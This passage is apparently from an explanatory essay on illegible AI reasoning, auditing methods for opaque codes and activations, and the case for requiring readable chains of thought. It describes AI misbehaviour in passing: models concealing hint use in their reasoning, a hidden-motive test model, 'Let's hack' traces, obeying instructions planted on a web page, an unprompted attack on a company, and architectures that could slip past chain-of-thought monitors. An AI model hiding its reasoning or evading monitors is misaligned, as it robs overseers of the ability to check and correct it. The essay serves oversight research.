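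In one example, R1 had to count the possible products of a chemical reaction. It began by restating the question clearly. Later, stray words such as "Sibelius" and "sulfuric Isaac" appeared among the chemical terms. By the end, almost no phrases were grammatical, although the model still marked its final answer, 2, in the usual format.

To test whether the illegible parts help, Jose cut off QwQ's reasoning at the first chunk graded 6 or higher and made the model answer from what came before. The number of wrong answers rose by 36%, and he concludes that the illegible text is useful to the model. However, the cut also removed any readable steps after that point and left the model less computation before its answer. Cutting readable reasoning short does harm too, as Ramji and colleagues found when they kept only the first 32 tokens. A comparison group of readable chains cut at similar points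 would make Jose's test more convincing.

Jose also sampled 100 answers to each question from QwQ and checked whether legibility correlated with accuracy. More legible chains did better on some questions and worse on others, and the average correlation was only 0.061. This is evidence against illegible reasoning being generally more effective, but it can't rule out a benefit. If the model tends to lapse into illegible text when an attempt is already going badly, the average would hide any help from that text.

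### Invented jargon in Claude's training

Claude was the exception in 2025, but a year later its reasoning had become harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes the model's reasoning as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models. Most of the difficulty comes from jargon and a telegraphic style, but in rare cases whole passages are almost completely illegible.

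*Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes the card's report that, in a few training environments, the model began to use invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis during long attempts at a task. It typically went back to normal language shortly before it called an external tool or replied to a person. Anthropic found this by sampling several hundred thousand transcripts and having older Claude models summarise them and rate how surprising or concerning they were. Researchers then reviewed the summaries and some of the transcripts.

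The sample quoted there looks like nonsense at first, with hyphens between all the words and long rows of skulls. It appears to be about a card game similar to FreeCell, in which the player moves cards between columns and can park a few in spare cells. If so, "K♣→t2" means moving the king of clubs to the second column, and curly brackets list the cards parked at one time. Lists of three cards are marked "FULL" and a list of four is marked with skulls, so there are probably three cells and the skulls indicate dead ends. A patient player could follow parts of the plan, but other parts add nothing to it, such as the German curse "verdammt" and a drawn-out "ARGH".

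The reasoning of later models has not become steadily harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that illegible and unfaithful reasoning is slightly more common in these two models than in Claude Opus 5, but less common than in Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. This comparison combines two problems, because a model can give a clear but false account of its reasoning, or a correct one in notation that nobody else understands.

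### Shorthand, drift or a by-product of rewards

Unreadable reasoning may be useful shorthand. In the card-game sample, the symbols have fairly consistent uses and save a lot of words. The model also switches back to ordinary language before it replies, which suggests that it can still write normally and does so when someone else has to use the text. Jose's near-zero correlation is evidence against the idea that such text makes answers more accurate. It is weaker evidence on whether shorthand saves tokens, which could matter whenever training limits the length of an attempt. Shorthand is also a much better explanation for "K♣→t2" than for "Sibelius" in a chemistry problem.

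The text may also drift without affecting the answer. If the reward ignores wording, small changes can accumulate over training. Once a chain contains a few odd words, the model continues from them, which would explain why the end of a chain is usually harder to read than the beginning. If this explanation is right, deleting the odd words should not make the answer worse. Jose's truncation test seems to contradict that, but it removed far more than odd words. Drift still makes the reasoning harder to check, because a reader can't easily tell which words matter.

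The third possibility is that the rewards produce the odd text and the model then comes to depend on it. In the GRPO example, the attempt that scored 8 got a value of 1.4, and so did every token in it. If the attempt contained a stray "Sibelius", training made that word more likely along with the steps that solved the problem. Over many attempts, a useless word should appear in bad answers about as often as in good ones, so the effects should roughly cancel, but they won't cancel exactly when the number of attempts is limited. A word that often came just before a successful step could then become a cue for that step, even though it adds nothing to the argument.

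Jose finds this account the most plausible and calls such text vestigial. It fits both of his main results, since removing the cues would do harm but chains with more of them would be no more accurate. But I would not apply it to every case. The card-game notes look mostly like shorthand with some clutter, while the later parts of R1's chemistry answer look like drift or vestigial cues.

A good way to tell these explanations apart would be to translate the odd passages into plain English, put the translations back into the chain of thought and let the model finish. If the passages were shorthand, a correct translation should preserve accuracy. If they were cues, accuracy should fall even though the translation kept the meaning. If they were drift, deleting them should make little difference. The experimenter would also need to make the same changes to readable passages as a control, since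 any edit leaves the model continuing from text it did not write.

A model could in principle also write obscurely to hide what it is doing. But Jose considers elaborate hidden messages unlikely, and Anthropic found little sign of deceptive actions in its training review.

The explanation matters to anyone who wants to keep reasoning readable for monitoring. If the odd text is drift or a by-product of rewards, training a model to write clearly should reduce accuracy only slightly. Jose cites the Claude models of 2025 as evidence, because they had both readable reasoning and leading scores. If the text is useful shorthand, plain language will at least take more tokens.

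## What an auditor can recover from an unreadable code

An auditor who finds unreadable tokens in a system's logs needs to find out what the tokens contain and how they affected the output. The five main methods are to run the code's decoder, train a probe on the code, replace tokens and watch the output, have another model translate the code, and ask the model that uses the code to explain it. Several of the most useful measurements come from attempts to read the vectors inside language models, which raise the same problems as image and sound codes.

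### Running the decoder

If the decoder rebuilds inputs that were not in its training data, the code and decoder together hold enough information to do so. The reconstruction doesn't show which information the language model used.

Suppose a code describes a photograph of a golden retriever on a lawn in four tokens, and the decoder restores the photograph perfectly. Two classifiers use the code to choose between "golden retriever" and "school bus". Each adds up one number per token, and a positive total favours the retriever:

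| Token | What the decoder draws | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Golden fur | +3 | 0 |
| 7 | A dog's face | +1 | 0 |
| 40 | Grass | 0 | +4 |
| 3 | Blue sky | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | +4 | +4 |

If the totals are log-odds, both classifiers give "golden retriever" a probability of 98%. The decoded picture is also the same for both. An auditor who looks at it will see a dog and probably assume that each classifier based its answer on the dog, but classifier B based its answer only on the grass.

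A decoder can also add detail that wasn't in the code, as the VQ-VAE did with wall textures. Even an accurate reconstruction may depend on only a small part of the code. Dingeto (2026) measured this in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* for a natural language autoencoder, whose code is ordinary English. One network, the verbaliser, describes a model's activation in a few phrases. A second, the reconstructor, is the decoder and rebuilds the activation from the description alone.

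Dingeto tested a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, whose reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction also stayed accurate when the descriptions were paraphrased and became much worse when the content words were masked, so it seems to depend much more on the general subject than on particular facts.

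### Training a probe

An auditor who has codes with known labels can train a probe, like the one used to find ImageNet classes in LQAE's tokens, without a decoder. For example, the auditor might train it on most of 1,000 image codes, labelled by whether the picture contains a person. If the probe predicts the remaining labels well, the codes contain information correlated with the presence of people.

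That "something" may be a correlate, such as a beach. The model may also ignore it. In the example above, a probe could find the dog's fur in the code whichever classifier was using it. One change to LQAE's training made the picture's class easier for a probe to find but harder for a frozen language model to use.

Probes can also go out of date. Dingeto fitted probes to a model's activations and then continued training the model. Within 1,500 steps, all six probes tested had fallen to about chance. A linear map from the new activations to the old ones restored the probes' performance without new labels, so the information was still there. An auditor who reused an old probe could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented the property.

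Accuracy is misleading when a property is rare, because a probe can score well by always predicting that the property is absent. In another experiment, Dingeto trained classifiers alongside a model to detect 512 content words. The classifiers reached a low loss by always predicting that a word was absent, and a new probe showed that training had not made the words any easier to detect. A better measure is the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

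Giving each class equal weight in the loss solved the problem. For 64 chosen words in Pythia-160M, a very small model, this training raised the AUC of fresh probes from 0.77–0.80 to 0.97–0.99. It had no detectable effect on the model's ordinary language loss. Developers could therefore make some content easier to audit, but only content they had thought of in advance.

### Sorting internal states into a codebook

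An auditor can also let an algorithm group a model's activations and then work out what each group means. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a relative of the VQ-VAE. This model quantises each word's activation at one layer, such as layer 8 of RoBERTa, and its decoder predicts the activations at a higher layer, such as layer 12. Garg and colleagues treat each codebook entry as a concept and describe it by the words that most often map to it.

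The entries reflect context as well as the word. In film reviews, "entertainment" mapped to one entry when the review was negative and to another when it was positive. Of all the words mapped to the first entry, 91% came from negative reviews, and of all those mapped to the second, 97% came from positive ones.

To test whether people could interpret the entries, Garg and colleagues showed 14 annotators word clouds for 19 film reviews. Each cloud contained the words that shared a codebook entry with the review's most influential word. The annotators had to guess, without seeing the review, whether the model had classified it as positive or negative. They also judged clouds made by an older clustering method.

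| Method | Guesses that matched the model | Average confidence (1–10) | Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 54.14% | 5.98 | 0.59 |
| Learned codebook | 78.20% | 8.44 | 0.864 |

Random guessing would match the model about half the time. The model had misclassified roughly half of these reviews, so the annotators could not have scored 78% just by identifying each review's true sentiment. But the 266 guesses per method covered only 19 reviews, and the annotators mostly agreed with one another, so the effective sample is close to 19. They got about 15 of those reviews right, which gives a standard error of about 9 or 10 points. The codebook is probably better than chance, but its lead over clustering is less certain.

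The decoder in this system also receives the original lower-layer activations, which are not rounded to the codebook. Good predictions of the higher layer therefore don't prove that the codebook entries contain the information needed to make them.

### Replacing one token

To find out what affects an output, the auditor has to change something. In the retriever example, the auditor can replace the grass token with one for asphalt, which counts as −4 for classifier B and 0 for classifier A. Classifier A still gives "golden retriever" a probability of 98%, while classifier B now gives 98% to "school bus". This replacement reveals a difference between the classifiers that a perfect decoder could not.

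If replacing a token changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. A third classifier might answer "golden retriever" whenever it detects either the fur token or the face token. An auditor who replaced them one at a time would see no effect and conclude that neither mattered. The output may also change only because the input is unfamiliar, as with the shuffled abstract tokens. And when a model reasons in abstract tokens, the hidden states behind them matter as well as the tokens' names.

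Garg and colleagues ran a related test on their codebook. They found the most influential word in each text, took the codebook vector for that word, and removed its direction from the vector for the whole text. They then used a probe to predict the text's label. For RoBERTa on film reviews, the probe's accuracy fell by 93.2%, from about 87% to 5.9%. For Llama-2-7B on news stories, it fell by only 1.6%.

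The 5.9% in the first result is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common labels, so removing the direction must have moved most of the reviews to the wrong side of the probe's boundary rather than just erasing their sentiment. This shows that the direction affects the probe's answers, but the probe was trained separately, and an auditor would want to see the model's own output change.

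### Asking a model to translate

Natural language autoencoders can also serve as translators, because an auditor can read the description that passes between their two networks. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced them as a way to read Claude's activations.

Training starts with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, learns to describe activations in text, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from those descriptions. Both first train on summaries, written by Claude, of the text preceding each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this reward does not require readable text. The descriptions stay in English because of the initial summaries and a penalty for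 moving too far from their style. For three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Šekrst and Geld argue that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the description has enough information to identify the activation. A false description could also identify it, just as "the man in the red hat" can pick out the right person when his hat is orange. Researchers have since checked the descriptions in several ways.

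#### Comparing claims with the source text

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. One judge model answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense, from the autoencoder's description alone. It also tried to pick the text's true continuation from ten options. A separate judge split each description into individual claims and compared them with the source text.

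| Model under study | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were useful even though most of their claims had no support in the text. One source text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its description supplied three wrong names, but correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name.

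An unsupported claim can still be true, because an activation can also contain the model's predictions about what comes next. But when Lek and colleagues trained their own autoencoders, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, so a better reconstruction score does not guarantee a more accurate translation.

#### Choosing between a true and a false account

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions help to distinguish true accounts from false ones. The test used the reconstructor in place of a human auditor to select the account that better fitted an activation. It selected the right description over descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one false claim edited in, it selected correctly only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard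 errors above chance.

The test was small, with 35 comparisons on one released autoencoder, and it treated the verbaliser's own description as the true account. Given Lek and colleagues' results, many of those descriptions probably contained errors, which would make the comparison less clear. In other ways the test was easy, because the reconstructor could compare each account with the real activation, which a human auditor cannot do, and the false claims were about the text, not the model's reasoning.

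A translator and its reconstructor can also develop a private code within ordinary English. In a simulation where Dingeto knew the correct content of every activation, this happened in all five runs with standard training. The translator used false wording that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. When an independently trained reconstructor replaced the original, the share of these false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. Denamganaï looked for the same problem by having an unrelated model rewrite the descriptions without changing their meaning. This had little effect on the reconstruction, so the released autoencoder did not seem to depend on private wording.

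#### Tasks with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that resemble real audits, with Qwen3-8B as the model under study. In one set, the task was to identify a blog author's age group, the period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. The descriptions evidently brought out information that Qwen could not report directly. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model might not need the descriptions for these tasks.

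In another test, Qwen had to complete office tasks with missing information, and Bazzani and Mossing kept the cases in which it invented an answer without admitting it. A judge then looked in the descriptions for signs that Qwen had made the answer up. On honest transcripts, the judge raised a false alarm about 1% of the time. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing could not use this test to compare versions of the method.

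Results on all the tests improved during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims throughout training reduced errors, partly by making the descriptions vague. Applying that reward only during a short final stage raised accuracy with less vagueness.

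Predicting what a model would do under different conditions seems harder. Bazzani and Mossing cite research by Karvonen and colleagues in which natural language autoencoders and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

#### Finding a hidden motive and editing a description

Anthropic tested its autoencoders on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. An auditing system had to discover the motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Access to the autoencoders' descriptions raised its success rate from less than 3% to between 12% and 15%.

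Descriptions can also suggest experiments. In one that Šekrst and Geld recount, the description of Claude's activation before the second line of a couplet mentioned "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. The researchers changed this to "mouse", turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the edited content can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the original description reported a plan, because the edit supplied the new word.

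Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions can be wrong. Its researchers look for recurring themes rather than trust individual claims, and try to confirm important findings by other methods.

### How small translation errors add up

An auditor often needs many details to be right at once. Suppose a translator gets each detail of a message right 95% of the time, the message has 20 details, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole translation is right is

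$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

Translations contain one mistake on average, and 64% contain at least one. To get the whole message right 95% of the time, the translator would need to get each detail right about 99.7% of the time.

Errors may cluster in the same messages. If the translator gets either every detail of a message right or every detail wrong, 95% accuracy per detail also means that 95% of messages are entirely right. The auditor therefore needs to know both the accuracy per detail and the share of messages that are entirely right.

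A second translator could help the auditor locate mistakes. If it is equally accurate and makes errors independently, the two will disagree on about two details in an average message, and the auditor can examine those. Both will be wrong about a given detail only 0.25% of the time, so they will share no errors in about 95% of messages. But two translators trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is much weaker evidence that the translation is correct.

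### Asking the model that uses the code

A model can sometimes describe a symbol it has learned to use. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B and trained only its embedding. Each training example contained a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer", followed by an answer with the chosen property, such as being flattering or one sentence long, but no example explained what the word meant.

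They then asked Gemma for synonyms and longer descriptions of the word. To test a description, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour it produced. On this scale, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples:

| Property of the answers | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
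| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The test can confirm descriptions that a person would reject. In an early experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained on one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the intended change. The same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. The odd wording does not fully explain this, because asking for a "record" answer left the length unchanged in later tests. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

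Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect the word whose embedding was copied at the start of training. The embedding for the word trained on frequent use of "like" started as a copy of the one for "single", and Gemma generated the synonyms "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

The long descriptions, too, are only partly Gemma's own account. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash summarised the answers as an instruction. Those answers could show the trained behaviour as well as describe it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected how often Gemma wrote "like", which no description had mentioned. This matters for judging whether a model can explain its own code, though an auditor may not care which model worked out the meaning.

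A description can also match the word's score without having the same meaning. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words, misspellings or strings of characters. This made the answers more wrong than the training examples, which explains the 127%. Measuring other properties of the answers, such as length and grammar, would help expose such differences.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post on the same work, says that researchers do not yet know when models can describe what they have learned. An auditor should therefore treat a model's description as a hypothesis and test it by substitution.

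### Intermediate tokens in DiffusionGemma

In June 2026, a team at Google DeepMind audited DiffusionGemma, a model whose intermediate states are partly unreadable. It writes text in blocks of 256 tokens, starting each block with random tokens and revising all of them together, usually over 12 to 16 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and one vector per position, which is an average of token embeddings weighted by the probability the model gives each token.

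In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) first tested how much of this information the model needs. They kept only the tokens with a probability above 0.03 and blurred the rest, and scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. The remaining tokens were therefore worth reading, because the model could evidently work from them.

They then collected these tokens from responses to 800 user prompts and compared them with the finished text. A token counted as explained if it met one of four conditions:

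1. It matched the final token at the same position.
2. It matched a final token up to ten positions away.
3. Its embedding was among the 50 nearest to that of the final token at the same position.
4. Its embedding was similarly close to that of a final token nearby.

Even at the first steps, more than 85% of the tokens above the 0.03 threshold fitted one of these categories. When Engels and colleagues instead took the eight most likely tokens at each position, many did not fit, especially at later steps. By then the model often assigned nearly all the probability to one token, so the other seven may have been noise, but the researchers could not rule out that those seven carried hidden reasoning.

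The categories are also broad. With 21 positions and 50 neighbours for each, more than 1,000 different tokens could count as explained at a single position. Common words such as "the" would sometimes qualify by chance. Comparing the intermediate tokens with the final text of an unrelated response would show how often this happens.

Knowing what a token resembles also doesn't explain what the model did with it. In one example, DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" for any 3 in the units place. It first wrote the 3, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text didn't show the digit it had used.

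Engels and colleagues leave open whether the uncategorised tokens contain information that a monitor needs. They found that DiffusionGemma's responses were about as useful to monitors as those of the corresponding Gemma 4 model, but these responses covered many blocks, and reasoning within one block could be harder to monitor. They also don't know whether the model's relative transparency comes from its design or from how Google trained it, so the result may not hold for later diffusion models.

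### What an audit record needs to contain

If an auditor keeps only a translation, nobody can later check it or replace it with a better one. A useful record would contain at least the following:

| Item | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The raw tokens, stored as numbers | A new tokeniser may split printed text differently, and a better translator may appear later |
| The exact versions of the encoder, codebook and decoder | After retraining, the same number can stand for something else |
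| The model's version, its full input and its sampling settings | These allow someone to rerun the model and recover its hidden states |
| The complete translation and the translator's version | A summary may leave out claims that turn out to be wrong |
| The translation's measured error and how the auditor measured it | Readers need to know how far to trust each claim |

For a model such as DiffusionGemma, the raw tokens should include those from intermediate steps. With 12 to 16 steps, that is at least 12 to 16 times as many entries to store as in the final text, and more if several likely tokens are kept for each position. Engels and colleagues note that giving all of these to a monitoring model would make its input much longer and more expensive.

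An auditor should measure the translator's error on messages with known content, of the same kind as the one under audit. The results should include the accuracy per detail, the share of messages translated without any mistake, and how often the translator reports something that is not there. The sample also has to be large enough. If an auditor checks 100 independent details and finds 95 correct, the standard error is about two percentage points. A true accuracy of 93% or 97% would fit that result almost as well, but the chance of getting all 20 details in a message right would be 23% at the lower accuracy and 54% at the higher.

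An auditor can check a name in a translation against the source text, but usually has no independent record of what the model was planning. The audit report should therefore mark claims about plans and motives as untested unless an experiment on the model supports them, even when the translator's measured error on names and dates is low.

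## Whether AI systems should be required to use language that people can read

Auditing an unreadable code takes a lot of work and may still leave claims about a model's plans untested. A simpler policy would be to stop developers from using such codes where oversight matters. The argument for a requirement has four steps:

1. People who oversee an AI system need a way to check why it acted.
2. That check needs a record that people can read.
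3. Unreadable codes take the record away.
4. AI systems should therefore keep to readable language.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps alone. Giving up a readable record might be worthwhile if the record was unreliable, if something else could replace it, or if keeping it had too many drawbacks. Most of the dispute is about these three possibilities.

Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, defends the first step, arguing that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability and that people must not give up the ability to scrutinize AI systems to make them more capable. An incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being instructed to, supports this argument. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said reading the models'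 chains of thought was one of the only ways to work out what had happened.

The main defence of the second step is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. Its claim is weaker than the step, since it treats readable reasoning as one useful check among several. *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) defends the third step, warning that new techniques at OpenAI may make monitoring difficult or impossible.

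Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry-wide standard on monitorable reasoning, which comes close to requiring readable language. Korbak and colleagues ask only that developers measure how well monitors can use a model's chain of thought, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They warn that firm commitments to preserve today's chains of thought could rule out better safety methods.

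### Why long reasoning has to pass through written tokens

The case for a readable record rests partly on the design of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all leading language models. Information moves upwards through its layers. Layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed at the same position and at earlier ones, but not what layer 50 computed at an earlier position. A result from the top of the network can get back to the bottom only as a written token.

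A model with 60 layers can carry out at most 60 steps in sequence before it has to write something down, counting each layer as one step. To solve a problem that needs 600 such steps, it has to write intermediate results as text at least nine times.

Korbak and colleagues argue that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand it by default. The need for working memory follows from the architecture, but readability depends on training, because models learn from human text and usually keep using words as people do. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could give its tokens entirely different meanings. Ramji and colleagues have since shown with their abstract tokens that this is practical, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that people can read the chain of thought.

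A change in architecture can weaken the first half too. In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used "recurrent depth". Kahn explains that such a model sends information through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. If 20 of the 60 layers in the example ran eight times, the model could take 40 + 160 = 200 steps before writing a token, and the 600-step problem would need only two written tokens.

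Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible. A limit preserves a weaker form of the argument, because the model can do more without writing but sufficiently long reasoning still has to appear in the text. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the method and taking it further.

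### Readable text that gives the wrong reasons

A readable record can still be false or leave out something important. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models hints about the answers to questions and checked whether the models' chains of thought mentioned using them. Claude mentioned the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Hiding What They Think From Users?* (2026). Anyone who assumed the chains of thought were complete would usually have missed the hint's influence.

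Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete, but they distinguish between a model that writes down its reasoning because it can't do the task otherwise and one that just tends to write things down. Using a hint takes very little reasoning, so a model can easily leave the hint out of its chain of thought. A long plan to sabotage a project unnoticed would be much harder to carry out without notes. They leave open whether the worst harms require long reasoning, and acknowledge that the notes for such a plan could look harmless while the incriminating part stayed in the model's activations.

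People can catch some failures even from an incomplete record of a model's reasoning. Models have written "Let's hack" while misbehaving, and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to" after falling for instructions planted on a web page. Suppose that a monitor that sees only a model's actions misses 40% of harmful acts, and a monitor that reads its reasoning misses 60%. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 24%, so adding the reasoning monitor, though it is the weaker one, catches two fifths of the harmful acts that the action monitor misses. This benefit disappears if the model writes nothing revealing whenever its actions look normal.

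Requiring AI systems to reason in readable language could make the text less faithful. To comply, developers might train the model to write in an approved style or avoid offensive content. Korbak and colleagues warn that such training may make the chain of thought a worse guide to how the model reaches its decisions. They take no position on whether to show the chain of thought to users, because fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would encourage developers to make it look safe.

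*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker, Anwar et al., 2026) describes a reward that may avoid some of this pressure. It favours reasoning that contains information about the model's output, and it uses neither human labels nor a monitor. The reward improved monitorability in all three models tested. Earlier training had made these models harder to monitor, for example by compressing their reasoning or by training them against a monitor.

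This is encouraging, but a string of abstract tokens could earn the same reward, so developers would also need a way to keep the text in ordinary language.

### Whether a translation could replace the original

Another objection is that most of a model's computation takes place in activations, which were never readable, so a ban on unreadable tokens would keep only a small part of the process readable. Mickens (2026) argues in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security* that both the text a model produces and the linguistic features researchers extract from inside it can be unreliable guides to its internal computation. If so, translating the activations into English may not solve the problem, because the translation could be unreliable in the same way.

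Translation can also lose information. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a word as an index into a codebook that a community of speakers shares. The word "car" takes up a few bytes, while a photograph of a car takes up a few hundred thousand. The listener fills in the missing detail from memory, and so pictures a somewhat different car from the speaker's. Someone who has only the words misses anything that the shared codebook has no name for.

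The detail lost in translation may matter to an auditor. Suppose a model's internal state encodes an 80% probability that the model is being tested, and a translator writes "this may be a test". The same sentence would fit a probability of 30%, so the auditor could not tell the two apart.

Reasoning in English also loses detail, but the model then works partly from the same reduced text that its reader sees. If it writes "this may be a test", its later steps build on those words. When a code is translated, the model continues from the full original while the auditor gets only the translation. This is a difference of degree, because a model that reasons in English can also use the hidden states it computed for its earlier words.

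A translator can also add information that isn't in what it translates. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, question whether descriptions of activations provide any special information about the model under study. The translator is a language model with its own knowledge, so it could write a plausible description that depends little on the activations.

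*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers could either keep a model's reasoning monitorable during training or train another model to translate it into text that a monitor can use. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) The roadmap also calls for tests of what models can do without a chain of thought, to establish that they could not cause a catastrophe in a single pass through the network.

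Those tests offer a good answer to the objection about activations. If a model performs poorly at dangerous tasks whenever it cannot write, its unreadable activations are less of a concern. If it performs well without writing, a rule about written tokens gives much less protection.

Reasoning might not need to be readable by people if an AI can read it. Monitoring of reasoning is already automated, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests studying whether an AI monitor can follow reasoning that people cannot. The BabelTele experiments make this plausible, since models answered questions from texts that most students could not understand. But someone still has to check the monitor. If the reasoning is in English, a person can look for mistakes in 100 cases the monitor passed, but they would have to rely on a second model if it is in an unreadable code.

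### Language at the boundary of a system

Readable reasoning also takes more computing power. In the abstract-token experiments, models reached similar scores on some tests with about a tenth of the tokens, and Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Opaque reasoning is also harder for competitors to train their own models on, which gives developers a commercial reason to use it. But a developer could protect English reasoning from competitors by showing it only to auditors.

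Xie and Alanwar give a more fundamental reason to doubt that models should think in words. They distinguish four places where an AI system could use language: its input, its output, its internal representation and the channel between agents. They then use evidence about people to decide where language belongs.

Across 17 languages, speech transmits about 39 bits per second. Xie and Alanwar attribute this rate to a slow serial stage in human thinking, which machines do not have. People with severe aphasia have lost most of their ability to speak or understand words, but they can still do arithmetic and algebra and reason about what others believe. Xie and Alanwar conclude that a model should use language to communicate with people but does not need it for its internal representation.

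The evidence about aphasia shows that brains can reason without language, but it is weaker support for a recommendation about how to build AI systems. Xie and Alanwar report that disabling the language-selective units of current language models ruins the models' performance on every task posed in words, so models lack the separation between language and reasoning found in people. Some of the machine-learning results they cite come from 2026 preprints, and they say readers should check those numbers against the published versions.

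They also acknowledge that their proposal increases capacity but reduces oversight, because a system that stops using human language is harder to audit. They would let agents use another code with each other only if a person can still audit it. In a 2025 demonstration, two voice agents detected that they were both machines and switched from English to modem-like sounds. The switch would meet this condition if a person could reliably decode the sounds, although decoding the words would not explain why an agent chose them.

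Xie and Alanwar's position is therefore compatible with a limited requirement that a system write out its reasons before taking an important action, even if it uses learned image codes internally. This requirement would not ensure that the reasons were accurate. Xie and Alanwar note that people, too, sometimes explain their choices with reasons that did not cause them.

### Two imaginary systems

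Two systems that assess loan applications might both refuse an applicant because of her postcode. One reasons in a code that people cannot read, but an accurate decoder translates its output as "refused because of postcode". The other reasons in fluent English but misreports its reasons, writing that her income is too low.

The first system is more transparent to an auditor who has the decoder. A loan officer without the decoder can learn nothing from it, but will know that. With the second system, the officer will probably believe the readable explanation and advise the applicant to return when she earns more, which leaves the officer worse informed than the unreadable system would have.

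The example assumes that the decoder is accurate. A real auditor would have to check this, and could test it by changing the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. A similar experiment would show that the second system's claim about income is false, because the application would still be refused with a higher income. English has a practical advantage here, because anyone who can submit a second application can test that claim. With the first system, people need the decoder to know what to test.

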